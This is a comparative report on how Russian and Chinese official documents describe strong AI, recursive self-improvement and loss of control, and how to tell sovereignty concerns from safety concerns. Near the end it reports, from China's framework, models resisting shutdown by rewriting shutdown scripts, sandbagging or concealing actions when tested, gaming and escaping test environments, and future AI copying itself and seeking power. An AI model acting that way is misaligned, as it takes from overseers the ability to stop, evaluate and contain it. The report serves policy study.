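# How Russia, China, Japan, India and the Gulf states describe artificial general intelligence and self-improving AI in official documents

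## The documents, their terms and how to tell a sovereignty concern from a safety concern

Since the late 2010s, governments around the world have published strategies, laws, guidelines and ethics codes for artificial intelligence. Most of this material covers research funding, computing power, training and privacy. A smaller part covers more distant or alarming prospects: machines that can do most human intellectual work, AI that improves itself, and systems that nobody can correct or switch off. Russia, China, Japan, India, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have all written about at least some of these prospects.

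"Non-Western" is a loose label for the group, since Japan belongs to the G7, the club of large rich democracies, and is a treaty ally of the United States. But all six get the best-known American models and chips from abroad, if they get them at all.

When one of these governments warns about advanced AI, it can be expressing a sovereignty concern or a safety concern. A sovereignty concern is that another state or a foreign company controls technology on which the country depends. A safety concern is that the system itself may do harm, whoever owns it, because people cannot foresee or control what it does. The usual remedy for dependence is to build at home quickly, while a safety concern may call for building more slowly or agreeing on limits with rivals. Readers who confuse the two will therefore misjudge which agreements a government might sign.

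### The terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most intellectual tasks people can do, rather than a narrow set such as translating or recognising faces. Russian officials usually write "strong AI" for roughly the same thing. The Kremlin's *On the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the Russian Federation* (2019), the decree that approved Russia's national AI strategy, uses both terms together. It describes strong AI as able to solve varied problems, think, interact and adapt to new conditions as a person does. It describes "weak" AI as able to do only highly specialised tasks, and places the machine-learning systems of 2019 in that class.

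Definitions of strong AI vary, though, even within one country. Evgeny Osadchuk (2025), in *Об основных направлениях развития технологий искусственного интеллекта как инструмента научных исследований*, describes it as a hypothetical system that could solve any task a person can, and adds that it remains an unattainable ideal for now. Osadchuk works at an organisation whose working group helped to revise the strategy. Vladimir Putin, in a speech reported by the state news agency TASS, described strong AI as technologies that "will outperform humans in key activities". So "strong AI" in a Russian text may mean a machine that equals a competent adult or one that outperforms everyone. The strategy's 2019 list of definitions had no separate entry for the term. Decree No. 124 of February 2024 added one, according to DataGuidance's *President issues amendments to the National AI strategy*.

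Recursive self-improvement is AI improving AI, with each improved system better able to make the next improvement. The worry is that if this loop runs without people, it may move too fast for them to check the results. The Chinese phrase, *ziwo digui tisheng*, appears in the preface to the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) from TC260, China's national standards committee for cybersecurity. The Russian phrase is the heading of clause 2.9 in the *Кодекс этики в сфере искусственного интеллекта*, the Russian industry's voluntary ethics code. The text under that heading is about strong AI and doesn't mention self-improvement again, so quoting the heading alone would wrongly suggest that the signatories had agreed to a rule on self-improvement.

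Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. "Control" by itself is more ambiguous. The Russian *kontrol* also means inspection or supervision, and when the ethics code puts the use of strong AI under state control, it means that the state supervises developers and users, not that people can control the system itself. The Chinese phrase *anquan kekong*, "safe (or secure) and controllable", is similarly ambiguous. TC260 uses this stock phrase for AI, but Chinese officials have also applied it to hardware and software that a foreign supplier cannot tamper with or cut off.

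| English | Chinese | Russian | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial general intelligence | 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*) | универсальный (сильный) искусственный интеллект, literally "universal (strong) AI" | 汎用人工知能 (*hanyo jinko chino*) |
| Recursive self-improvement | 自我递归提升 (*ziwo digui tisheng*) | рекурсивное самосовершенствование (*rekursivnoe samosovershenstvovanie*) | 再帰的自己改善 (*saikiteki jiko kaizen*) |
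| Loss of control | 失控 (*shikong*) | потеря контроля (*poterya kontrolya*) | 制御不能 (*seigyo funo*) |
| Safety | 安全 (*anquan*) | безопасность (*bezopasnost*) | 安全性 (*anzensei*) |
| Security | 安全 (*anquan*) | безопасность (*bezopasnost*) | セキュリティ (*sekyuriti*) |

The terms in the Japanese column, the Chinese term for AGI and the Russian term for loss of control are the ordinary words in those languages, but a particular ministry may prefer others. Many Japanese writers use the English abbreviation AGI.

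### One word for safety and security

Most of the confusion comes from the terms in the last two rows of the table. English distinguishes safety, which is protection from accidents and unexpected harm, from security, which is protection from attack and sabotage. Chinese and Russian each have one everyday word for both. Japanese and Arabic can make the distinction, and Arabic does so with *salama* for safety and *amn* for security. India publishes its main AI policy documents in English.

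The same Chinese word can be translated as "safety" or "security". TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* originally came with an English title that used "security". Translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) chose "safety" instead, explaining in a note that the document mainly discusses accidents and unforeseen problems rather than deliberate abuse or sabotage. TC260's later Framework 3.0 uses "safety" in its English title and chapter headings. A reader with only the English might see a change of policy, although the Chinese word is the same in both documents. DigiChina's *Key Chinese Think Tank's "AI Security White Paper" (Excerpts)* (2019) makes the opposite choice, using "security issues" in a passage that opens with Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics. "Safety" would have fitted better, because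 Asimov's laws are about robots that hurt people.

The Russian word *bezopasnost* can mean "security" or "safety", and the translator's choice affects how a document reads. Paragraph 19 of the Kremlin's 2019 decree, *О развитии искусственного интеллекта в Российской Федерации*, lists principles with short labels, and item (b) is labelled *bezopasnost*. The English version translates the label as "security", but in paragraph 21(d), in a phrase about people who do dangerous jobs, it translates the same noun as "employee safety". Both translations are acceptable. Item (b) forbids using AI to harm people or organisations on purpose, and it also calls for preventing and reducing the risk of negative consequences from using AI. The label "security" makes the whole item seem to be about hostile actors, while "safety" draws attention to the second provision and makes the Kremlin seem concerned about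 accidents. Since the Russian word favours neither reading, the text after the label is better evidence of what the item means than the label itself.

The Chinese word *anquan* also has a political sense. In China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), Alex Colville examines Chinese standards for generative AI that require developers to keep at least 2,000 test questions and refresh them every month. The standards list 31 risks, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top. Ten of the 17 companies that signed a Chinese industry pledge on AI *anquan* in December 2024 had contributed to those standards. Colville concludes that Western researchers who see Chinese and Western ideas of AI safety converging should be careful.

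The Chinese word *anquan* is broad enough to cover both a chatbot that gives the wrong answer about Taiwan and a system that escapes its operators' control. A Chinese text about loss of control is therefore not necessarily about censorship. The two concerns have to be distinguished by the harm each sentence describes, because the same word is used for both.

### What binds and what does not

A statement in a decree is a different kind of evidence from the same statement in a speech. The list below ranks the relevant kinds of document from most to least legal force. The order is approximate because countries differ.

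| Kind of document | Force | What it can prove about a government's view |
|---|---|---|
| Law or decree | Binds ministries, and sometimes companies and citizens | The position to which the state has committed itself |
| Cabinet plan | Directs ministries and budgets | What the government means to spend money and effort on |
| Ministry guideline | Companies follow it by choice, often with a regulator watching | How the responsible ministry wants others to behave |
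| Standards-body framework | None by itself, but may lead to binding standards | Which risks official experts think worth managing |
| Voluntary ethics code | Loosely commits those who join | What industry accepts and officials are content with |
| Leader's speech | None | What the leader wanted a particular audience to hear |
| Party journal | None in law, though Party officials read it for guidance | What the ruling party is willing to print under its own name |

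How binding a statement is depends on the clause as well as the document. Putin's 2019 decree ordered the Russian government to report to him every year and to set aside money in the budgets for 2020 to 2030, and the principles in paragraph 19 are obligatory for anyone carrying out the strategy. Paragraph 9 describes strong AI as a scientific problem and adds that solving it may have negative as well as positive consequences, but it doesn't require anyone to do anything. It is good evidence that the Kremlin was aware of the idea in 2019, but weak evidence that the Kremlin meant to act on it.

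China's safety frameworks are the main example of a standards-body text. The committee released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026 under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration, the country's internet regulator, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). It is not mandatory, but Wen Yuheng, a scholar of AI law interviewed in CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), said regulators can measure companies against it. Such texts can also lead to formal standards work. Ten days after version 2.0 came out, the committee invited organisations to help draft a standard for grading AI risks, according to Sheehan and Singer's *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025). They judge that version 2.0 was written mainly for a domestic audience. That makes it better evidence of official thinking than a text written for foreign diplomats would be.

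A voluntary code is harder to interpret because the government did not sign it. Russia's ethics code covers only civilian AI, and joining is optional, though there is a small incentive: membership may count in a company's favour when support measures are on offer. HSE University reported that, at the signing, a deputy prime minister recalled Putin asking the AI community for such a code in December 2020. Because industry wrote the code at Putin's request, its wording shows what the Kremlin was comfortable with rather than what it would have written itself.

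That history also shows the limits of the ranking, which measures legal force rather than political weight. A request from Putin does not appear in the upper rows of the table, but it still led to a code. Where officials follow one man or one party, a speech can be the earliest sign of a new rule, or a remark that nobody acts on. Readers can usually tell which it was from later documents.

### The ownership test

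A stated worry is usually a safety concern if it would remain even if the whole system were built and owned domestically, including the chips, the model, the data centre and the company that runs it. If the worry would disappear, it is usually a sovereignty concern.

A sovereignty concern can be told from a safety concern by asking whether it would remain if the AI developer were a domestic company under national law. An invented example of a sovereignty concern is "Our hospitals rely on foreign models, and the supplier could withdraw them at any time." This concern would disappear because the supplier would no longer be foreign. Another invented sentence, "A system that rewrites its own code may develop in ways its operators cannot predict or stop," describes a safety concern, because the risk is the same wherever the developer is based.

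The Russian decree states a sovereignty concern clearly. Item (d) in paragraph 19 is "technological sovereignty", which the decree defines as self-sufficiency achieved mainly through domestic technology. The 2024 revision attributes new challenges partly to "unilateral restrictive measures introduced by unfriendly countries", as quoted by TASS. Such sanctions lose most of their effect on a country that makes everything itself.

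Two kinds of worry need to be excluded before applying the test, because they would pass it for the wrong reason. The first is misuse, meaning people using AI to attack, defraud or harm others. A fraudster can use a domestic model as easily as a foreign one, so this worry applies to both, but the danger comes from the fraudster. The ban on intentional harm in the first half of item (b) of the Russian decree belongs in this category. The second is political content. Chinese regulators apply their content rules to Chinese chatbots, so this worry doesn't depend on foreign ownership either, but it is not a fear that people will lose control of a machine.

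The test gives no clear answer for some sentences, such as this third invented example: "Critical infrastructure must not depend on AI whose behaviour we can neither inspect nor correct." If the model is foreign, the obstacle may be a company that refuses to open it up, and domestic ownership removes that obstacle. But an engineer with full access to a large neural network may still be unable to explain what it does or reliably fix it, so domestic ownership resolves only part of the concern.

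A sentence that expresses both concerns is best labelled "both". The remedy that the drafters propose can then help show which concern weighs more. A demand for national models and chips suggests sovereignty, while a demand for testing, human override and a way to shut the system down suggests safety. The remedy is only a clue, since a ministry can ask for domestic models precisely because it wants to test them. The test also classifies only what officials write, so if a government words a preference for its own companies as a safety rule, the sentence will still be classified as a safety concern.

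### When silence counts

A document's omission of loss of control can be informative, but it counts as evidence only after a search of the full text, in the original language, for a stated list of terms. Searching a press release, a summary or translated excerpts is not enough.

The official English version of Russia's ethics code, AI Alliance's *AI Ethics Code* (2023), has "general" in clause 2.9 where the Russian has "strong", so someone who searched the English for "strong AI" would miss the clause that deals with it. Searching the Russian code for an exact phrase copied from the decree would fail too, because Russian words change their endings with grammar and the code shortens "artificial intelligence" to two letters where the decree spells it out. Chinese has several phrases for recursive self-improvement, including the standards committee's and 递归自我改进.

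Counting how often a term appears also does not measure worry, since a subsidy rule and a warning each count once. Arkhiereev (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reports that the term "artificial intelligence" appeared in about 80 official Russian documents in September 2019, about 900 in December 2023 and more than 1,200 in May 2025. That increase shows much more attention to AI.

If a proper search of a document finds no mention of a subject, that proves only that the drafters left it out of that document. How much the omission matters depends on the document's purpose. There is no reason to expect a plan for buying computers to discuss machines that escape human control, but if a ministry sets out to list the risks of advanced AI and leaves out that risk, the omission is worth reporting.

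## Russia: strong AI as a national goal and a matter for state control

Vladimir Putin approved a national AI strategy in October 2019 and amended it in February 2024. Between those dates, Russian companies and officials wrote an ethics code with a clause on strong AI. Putin has also talked about advanced AI at AI Journey, an annual Moscow conference held by the state-owned bank Sberbank, and last did so on 26 November 2026. The Kremlin gave strong AI a paragraph in 2019, as a research problem, and five years later Putin was telling Russians they had a duty to take part in a global race to build it.

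### The 2019 strategy

Decree No. 490 approved a strategy that runs to 2030. The strategy first mentions strong AI in its definitions, where it defines "prospective" AI techniques as methods for creating fundamentally new products, including strong AI. Its examples include designing physical objects automatically, learning from small or partly labelled sets of data, and "automatic machine learning". The last phrase usually means software that picks and tunes a learning model without a specialist's help. This resembles recursive self-improvement in a limited way, since a machine does part of the work of building another machine. The strategy lists it as something for Russian scientists to develop, without any warning.

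Paragraph 9 of the strategy warns of negative as well as positive consequences of creating strong AI. It attributes the negative ones to "social and technological changes" that accompany the development of AI. Mass unemployment fits that description well, and the strategy's first principle protects the right to work and promises people the chance to learn new skills. The description is a poor fit for a machine that its operators cannot switch off, because the trouble would come from the machine itself.

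Paragraph 8 is closer to a safety concern. It says that neural networks are extremely difficult to interpret, and that this poor understanding lowers trust in AI and may hold back its development. It does not add, as someone worried about loss of control would, that people cannot reliably restrain a system they don't understand. The Kremlin's Russian text has a person "cancelling" the doubtful results where the English has a user "rejecting" them. The original is therefore slightly nearer to the idea of human override, but the concern in both versions is that the technology's spread could be held back.

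Strong AI is also missing from the strategy's own goals, which paragraph 23 lists as welfare and quality of life, national security and the rule of law, and a competitive economy with leading positions in AI. In 2019, then, strong AI was one aim of Russian research but not a national goal.

The same chapters are much more definite about sovereignty. The strategy says that the few leading players on the world market are working to secure their dominance and putting up barriers against everyone else. It calls itself a necessary condition for Russia's technological independence, and predicts that the country will fall behind economically if it fails to develop competitive AI. It made this argument more than two years before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and the sanctions that followed gave the Kremlin a stronger case for technological independence.

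### The 2024 amendments

Putin announced a new edition of the strategy in November 2023. BusinessWorld's *Putin says West cannot have monopoly on AI* (2023) reports that he told a Moscow conference that banning AI was impossible and that a Western monopoly would be dangerous and unacceptable. The main change he promised was broader research into generative AI and large language models, according to Interfax's *Putin to endorse AI development strategy shortly*.

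Decree No. 124 followed in February 2024, with about 40 pages of changes. It included new definitions of strong AI, large generative models and AI models in general, as DataGuidance noted. Other Russian documents borrow the strategy's vocabulary. The ethics code, for example, does not define strong AI and refers readers to the laws and strategic documents in force. By changing the strategy's definition, Putin therefore also changed the scope of a clause that hundreds of organisations had already signed.

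The amendments express sovereignty concerns about foreign governments more bluntly than the 2019 text. They cite sanctions by "unfriendly countries" (the official Russian term for states that have imposed them) and a decision to restrict access to AI technologies, which they attribute to unfair competition by those countries. TASS also quotes a complaint about "additional international barriers" to AI development in Russia.

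Alongside the sanctions, the drafters list some difficulties that a country can have without any foreign pressure, including too few skilled people and too little innovative research. These are weaknesses rather than concerns about sovereignty or safety.

The decree's numerical targets are modest for a country that wants to lead in AI. Russian companies sold about 12 billion roubles of AI development and related services in 2022, and the decree sets a target of at least 60 billion a year by 2030, or roughly $656 million at the exchange rate of the time. Universities should produce 15,500 AI graduates a year, up from 3,000. Another target is for at least 80% of citizens to trust AI by 2030, compared with 55% in 2022. This is consistent with paragraph 8, which describes distrust as an obstacle to overcome. A ministry could reach the trust target by making AI more trustworthy or by persuading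 people that it already is, and no one could tell which from the figure alone.

### The ethics code and clause 2.9

The 2021 code is formally an industry code, but the government was involved at every stage. According to ITMO, a university in St Petersburg and one of the first signatories, the AI Alliance wrote it together with the government's Analytical Center and the Ministry of Economic Development. Russia's largest technology companies had founded the Alliance in 2019. Other early signatories included Sberbank, the search company Yandex, the internet group VK, the oil company Gazprom Neft and the state nuclear corporation Rosatom. HSE reported that Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Chernyshenko was confident the text fully met the request Putin had made the year before.

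The most important clause here is 2.9, "Control of the recursive self-improvement of AI systems". In the Russian original, its first sentence recommends that signatories cooperate in finding and checking information about how so-called universal ("strong") AI systems might be created, and in preventing the threats such systems may pose. The second sentence places the use of strong AI technologies under state control.

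The two English versions differ in meaning. The AI Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Code of Ethics* (2021) omits "information" from the first sentence, so companies seem to promise to work together on identifying and verifying methods of creating strong AI, which sounds like a joint engineering project. The other version, also from the AI Alliance, restores "information" and the sceptical "so-called". Both keep the sentence on state control.

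Clause 2.9 gives a company that hears of a rival's breakthrough in strong AI grounds to tell other companies and help check the report. It doesn't tell a company to disclose its own laboratory's findings, and it uses the word "recommended", whereas the document uses "must" for obeying the law and protecting personal data. People sometimes summarise the clause as a promise to share information about strong AI, which is roughly right but slightly overstates it.

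The second sentence has a bigger gap because it covers only the *use* of strong AI. A system that improves itself would do so during development, possibly long before anyone sold or used it, and the dangerous period might already have passed by then. The heading refers to control of self-improvement, but neither sentence makes anyone responsible for watching for it, sets a point at which work should stop or requires a way to shut the system down.

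It is also unclear whose work the clause covers. According to ITMO's article on the signing, the university already works on strong AI, which it defines as systems for complex creative tasks that only people could do before. By that definition, state control should already extend to a university laboratory. If strong AI is instead an ideal that remains out of reach, as Evgeny Osadchuk describes it, the clause covers no current work.

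Clause 3.1 does more for human control, although it does not mention strong AI. It calls on signatories to keep every AI system under human supervision, to a degree that depends on the system's purpose, and to let a person cancel or prevent socially or legally significant decisions. The clause adds the qualification "where reasonably applicable". In TASS's *Code of AI ethics does not contain exact technology definitions — expert*, Ludmila Bogatyreva, who headed the digital department at the agency Polylog, asked what the criteria for reasonable applicability were. Her complaint is fair, because a company that finds human override expensive can decide for itself that it is not reasonable.

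Under the code, signatories should also consider possible as well as known risks, and how large those risks could be in the short and long term. For critical systems, a risk assessment by a neutral outsider or an official body is welcome, provided that it doesn't harm the system's performance or expose trade secrets. Companies that sign should appoint an ethics officer, preferably within two months, and a commission keeps a public register of signatories. The code sets no penalty for violations, and the AI Alliance describes it as nonbinding.

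Membership has still grown. In September 2024 a government AI centre announced 423 new signatures at one event, bringing the total to 820, according to DataGuidance's *423 organizations sign AI Code of Ethics*. Global Digital Forum's *From Principles to Practice* puts the 2025 figure at over 900, including more than 50 international companies and some federal and regional government bodies. These totals are evidence that the code is easy to join, but only weak evidence of how signatories view strong AI, since a regional hospital or a small software firm can sign without expecting clause 2.9 to apply to it.

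### Putin's speeches in 2024 and 2026

The Kremlin's *AI Journey international conference* (2024), a transcript of the event on 11 December that year, contains Putin's fullest remarks on strong AI. He began with the new reasoning models and said that a growing number of experts expect progress in reasoning to lead to strong AI "in the foreseeable future". He then argued that Russia needs its own research capacity for the sake of its scientific, technological and "worldview" sovereignty.

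Worldview sovereignty is the less familiar idea. Putin argued that people bring their values, language, history and national interests into the AI systems they build, so a country that wants to decide its own future must build such systems itself, with willing partners. He wanted Russian developers to draw on the country's philosophers and religious thinkers as well as its mathematicians, and he called it "our direct duty" to take part as equals in the race for strong AI.

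This sovereignty concern is unusual because it would remain even if the foreign supplier were perfectly reliable. The worry about chips is that a supplier may cut them off, whereas here the product itself carries somebody else's outlook. Domestic ownership would still solve the problem, at least in Putin's view.

He had described strong AI as technology that would surpass people in key activities. In the speech he proposed an international session in Russia on the future of AI, partly so that governments and researchers could respond to "emerging challenges and risks", but he didn't name any risk that strong AI itself might pose. German Gref, the head of Sberbank, later raised more specific concerns about fakes and about criminals who use AI to empty people's accounts, but both are forms of misuse.

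Two of Putin's passing remarks suggest that he had at least encountered the idea of machines taking over decisions from people. When he spoke about the values that go into algorithms, he added that humans lay down the principles "at least for the time being". Later, in a discussion of teaching, he agreed that AI should help teachers and not replace them, but predicted that the distinction between helping and replacing would blur, possibly quite soon. He did not base any policy on either remark. Elsewhere in the session he praised AI-assisted government decisions as "substantiated and understandable to the people", which is hard to reconcile with his own strategy, which acknowledges that neural networks are extremely difficult to interpret.

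By November 2026 the Russian president's emphasis had changed. According to Russian news reports, he told that year's conference that AI had reached a qualitatively new level of autonomy, and called for Russia to define clearly which actions AI has no right to take without a human. This went further than the ethics code. Clause 2.9 of the code covers the state's supervision of how strong AI is used, whereas a list of forbidden actions would limit what the system itself may do, and would apply to ordinary AI agents as well as to strong AI.

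His reasons covered both accidents and misuse. He warned that AI with unrestricted access to information systems could multiply the consequences of human mistakes and malicious acts. He also cited a steep rise in incidents around the world. He said specialists were calling October 2026 "black October" because of a surge in cyberattacks that used AI, and the Kremlin's answer was effective protection for the state, critical infrastructure, citizens and business. This part of the speech concerns misuse, because cyberattacks have human attackers. The accidents and the limits on agents are a safety concern, and they would apply to a Russian agent running on Russian servers.

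In the speech, Putin again argued that AI must be sovereign because of the values its makers train it on, a Kremlin theme from 2024. He also insisted that Russia must not end up in a position where others cut it off from AI technology, according to the newspaper Vedomosti's summary of the Kremlin line. His warning against excessive bans qualifies the rest of the speech, because the Kremlin wants human control over what agents do but also wants rules that don't slow Russian developers down.

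Izvestia reported that Putin also proposed extending the national strategy to 2036 and improving the regulation of new technologies. A new Kremlin strategy would be a natural place to list the actions that only people may take. If the drafters include such a list, ministries will have to follow what was previously only a remark at a conference.

### The ownership test, clause by clause

The table applies the ownership test to the main Russian passages.

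| Passage | Stated worry | Would it remain under Russian ownership? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 strategy, paragraph 8 | People cannot interpret neural networks | Yes | Safety, although the drafters treat it as a problem of trust |
| 2019 strategy, paragraph 9 | Social and technological changes may do harm | Yes | Safety in a broad sense, but not loss of control |
| 2019 strategy, paragraphs 16 to 18 | A few foreign leaders dominate the market | No | Sovereignty |
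| 2024 amendments | "Unfriendly countries" restrict access | No | Sovereignty |
| Ethics code, clause 2.9, first sentence | Strong AI may carry threats | Yes | Safety |
| Ethics code, clause 2.9, second sentence | None stated; the state should control use | Unclear | Both |
| Ethics code, clause 3.1 | AI may make important decisions without a person | Yes | Safety |
| Speech of 2024 | Foreign values shape AI | No | Sovereignty |
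| Speech of 2026, on agents | AI may act without a human | Yes | Safety |
| Speech of 2026, on "black October" | Attackers use AI | Yes, but the danger comes from the attacker | Misuse |
| Speech of 2026, on access | Others may cut Russia off | No | Sovereignty |

Russian officials clearly have safety concerns, but they mostly express them in general terms or in voluntary rules. They name a cause for their concerns about sovereignty, however, and those in the strategy have the force of a decree.

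### What "state control" means

The second sentence of clause 2.9 is the hardest to classify because it calls for state control without stating what problem that control should solve. It can be read as a safeguard against AI itself. The clause's heading is about self-improvement and the preceding sentence is about preventing threats, so state control appears to be a response to those threats. The Russian word *kontrol* also supports this reading because it can mean inspection, and a state can inspect something without owning it.

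The AI Alliance's second English version of the code removes the references to Russia. It replaces Russian law with "national legislation", changes a "national school" of AI development into an international one and leaves the secretariat's name blank, so it was evidently a template for organisations in other countries. It keeps the sentence on state control, which in that setting can only mean that each state should supervise strong AI on its own territory. If the sentence were meant to claim a strategic asset for Moscow, the Alliance would have no reason to recommend the same claim to other countries.

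The other reading is that the state wants strong AI for itself, and the evidence for this comes mainly from outside the code. Putin speaks of a race, wants AI to strengthen the country's defence capability, and has put state-owned Sberbank at the head of the effort. The code also exempts military systems, which would be odd if the main fear behind it was that strong AI might escape control, although an industry association could hardly have written rules for the army anyway.

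The wording alone favors the first reading. The code also dates from 2021, before the wartime sanctions and Putin's talk of a race, so it would be a mistake to interpret it in light of the 2024 speech. The second reading seems a more realistic forecast of what the Kremlin would do with strong AI if a Russian company built it. Both readings could easily be true, as they are of nuclear material, which governments inspect because it is dangerous and guard because it is valuable.

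As a safeguard, the clause relies on the state to supervise impartially, but a government that has declared itself a competitor in the race has a reason to let its own project continue. Even strict inspectors can prevent loss of control over the system only if someone knows how to test and stop it.

### Standards, testing and computing power

Russian work on testing consists mostly of technical standards. *AI regulation in Russia* (2024), an overview by the Russian cybersecurity company Kaspersky, describes a standards committee, TC 164, with 68 member organisations. By June 2024 Russia had more than 100 national AI standards, for fields such as healthcare, transport and agriculture. Those that Kaspersky groups under AI safety deal with functional safety, trust, quality, the robustness of neural networks, risk management, big data, bias and ethics. The functional safety standard covers critical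 infrastructure and adds requirements according to the level of risk.

Judging by their titles, none of the standards on Kaspersky's list is about strong AI or self-improvement. They do cover useful subjects, and a robustness test for a neural network in a power station will catch some failures. In May 2024 the digital ministry also backed a consortium to research AI security. Its members include the Academy of Cryptography, a national centre for digital cryptography and an institute for system programming. That membership suggests a focus on protecting AI from attackers, which is different from testing whether a capable model will follow its operators' instructions.

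The strategy's larger aims depend on computing power, where Russia's means fall furthest short of its goals. Developers need large numbers of advanced chips to train the most capable models. A commentary in The Moscow Times (2024), a publication critical of the Kremlin, argued that the invasion of Ukraine had driven out talent, strained the budget and brought sanctions that deny Russia those chips. The amended strategy also lists a lack of computing capacity among the country's new challenges.

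Putin has tried to deal with the shortage more than once. In November 2023 he asked the government, the AI Alliance and the Academy of Sciences to find a way to give scientists, including graduate students, access to Russia's supercomputers. Three years later he proposed a partnership between the state and private companies to build data centres quickly.

Russia is also short of money. At the 2024 conference Gref mentioned that Shanghai had created a fund of 100 billion yuan (over $10 billion) for AI, biomedicine and chips. That is more than fifteen times the Russian strategy's target for annual sales in 2030, although a one-off fund and yearly sales are not directly comparable.

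Putin told the 2024 conference that Russia must become a world leader in both creating and using AI. The plan that civil servants have to carry out is less ambitious, and officials seem to know that Russia is behind. Kesarev's *AI Regulation in Russia*, a consultancy's analysis, finds that the federal AI project for the years to 2030 and its indicators are based on "catch-up development".

This gap makes the Russian statements on strong AI less significant, because a promise to put strong AI under state control is easy to make while no Russian company is close to building it. The shortage of chips also makes safety research harder. Engineers who cannot train a frontier model cannot observe one misbehaving during training, and have to rely on open-weight models and other people's papers. Being behind may also explain why the 2026 speech dwelt on cyberattacks. For a country in that position,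 the most capable AI systems are mostly foreign, and the most immediate danger is that somebody will use them against it.

The Kremlin is trying to get around the shortage by working with China, which creates another dependence. On 1 January 2025 it published an instruction from Putin to the government and Sberbank to deepen AI research cooperation with China, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Putin orders Russian government, top bank to cooperate with China on AI*. The article adds that the alliance with Beijing has helped Russia get technology and equipment that Western sanctions block. China is not on Russia's list of unfriendly countries, but Chinese suppliers can also withhold chips, and Chinese models also reflect foreign values.

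## China's AI safety frameworks, 2024 to 2026

The Chinese standards committee TC260 has published a version of its AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024, and all three versions discuss machines that escape human control. Russian officials mostly mention the subject only in passing. TC260 wrote the three versions under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), and none is binding.

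In both the first and latest versions of its framework, TC260 prioritizes developing AI and treats preventing risk as the starting point and goal of its own work. Version 3.0 contains no principle that developers should slow down. This fits the view in CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) that Chinese policymakers largely regard AI as powerful but governable.

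### One scenario in three wordings

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) lists AI escaping control as the last of 26 risks, under "ethical risks", after discrimination and the disruption of the traditional social order. The committee writes in a single sentence that, as the technology develops, AI may acquire outside resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and try to take control from humans. It gives no example and doesn't explain how one step would lead to the next.

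Self-awareness differs from the other items in that list because there is no agreed test for it, whereas an engineer could observe a program copying itself or taking over computing power. The rest of the scenario doesn't require self-awareness either, since a program that spreads to other machines is hard to remove even if it isn't self-aware.

Version 2.0, from September 2025, adds the risk of a sudden leap in intelligence. If AI improves gradually, people have time to notice and adjust, but after a leap they may be relying on safeguards designed for a much weaker system. TC260 also added a governing principle on preventing loss of control, which none of the four principles in Version 1.0 covered. Sheehan and Singer identify loss of control and the abuse of open-source models as the two growing concerns in the 2025 text.

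Version 3.0 adds recursive self-improvement to the preface. After discussing automated cyberattacks and digital risks that spread into the physical world, the preface turns to the longer term. TC260 writes that AI has already shown a "self-accelerating trend" (自加速态势), in which models and algorithms learn and optimise on their own and recursively improve themselves. It calls for attention and vigilance over whether the technology's speed and direction will exceed what people can foresee and control.

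| Version | The scenario | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2024 | Future AI may acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and try to take control | Last entry in the list of risks |
| 2.0, September 2025 | Adds a sudden leap in intelligence | List of risks, alongside a new principle on preventing loss of control |
| 3.0, September 2026 | AI already shows a self-accelerating trend of recursive self-improvement, which may or may not outrun human foresight and control | Preface, alongside a revised version of the principle |

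The main change is that the committee in 2026 describes the acceleration as already visible and leaves only its outcome open, whereas in 2024 the whole scenario lay in the future. English readers can easily miss this. The summary above Thorbecke's *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026), a column in The Korea Times, describes AI that "may show" a self-accelerating trend, but the Chinese sentence contains the word 已, "already".

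In another respect, the 2026 preface is milder. It describes a technology that may develop too fast or in an unexpected direction, which could happen without any system having hostile aims. It does not mention machines that seek power or try to seize control.

TC260 gives no measurement or example to support its claim about self-acceleration. Chinese companies have since discussed the idea openly. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the AI company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". These are ambitions and opinions rather than results, but they suggest that TC260's preface was not only about American laboratories. The Party journal *Qiushi* went further in November 2026 and warned of a threat to human survival.

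The idea of self-improving AI may be older than the framework. A white paper on AI security standards that TC260 published in 2019 reportedly mentions algorithms that improve themselves. (This is not the think-tank white paper that DigiChina translated the same year.) The report is second-hand and weak evidence for the history of the idea. If it is correct, the committee had come across self-improvement five years before version 1.0, yet none of the 26 risks in that 2024 version involves AI that improves AI.

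### How version 3.0 sorts risks

Version 3.0 divides risks into three classes. Inherent risks come from flaws in the technology itself, including its models, algorithms, data and computing facilities. Application risks arise when people use AI, including when they misuse it by accident or on purpose. Derivative risks are the wider effects on society, the environment, culture and ethics, and TC260 says they may even include AI escaping human control. The official English headings translate the same Chinese word as "secondary" in the chapter on risks and "derivative" in the chapter on countermeasures, so English readers may think these are different classes.

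The official text of version 1.0 has only the first two classes of risk, although Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, a commentary with a translation of the CAC's announcement, says it had all three. Legal scholar Wen Yuheng told CCTV News that the attention to derivative risks began with version 2.0. Xi Jinping has since used similar terms and called for managing AI's "intrinsic and derivative risks", in the words of ChinaTechNews' *China's Strategic Response to AI Escaping Human Control* (2026).

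The classification lists full loss of control as a derivative risk, but some of its elements now appear much earlier, under inherent risks. The committee's entry there covers models that behave in ways people don't expect. To complete a task, such a model may break rules, obtain system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, and get around safety protections. It may even deceive its testers, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions.

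A box beside this entry gives three examples from industry reports:

- Some models refused to stop after a user told them to shut down, and rewrote or disabled the shutdown script so that they could carry on with the task.
- Others recognised that they were in a test and deliberately performed worse, or concealed what they had done, to get a more favourable result.
- Models trying to raise their test scores exploited weaknesses in the test environment, broke out of it and hacked into real systems outside.

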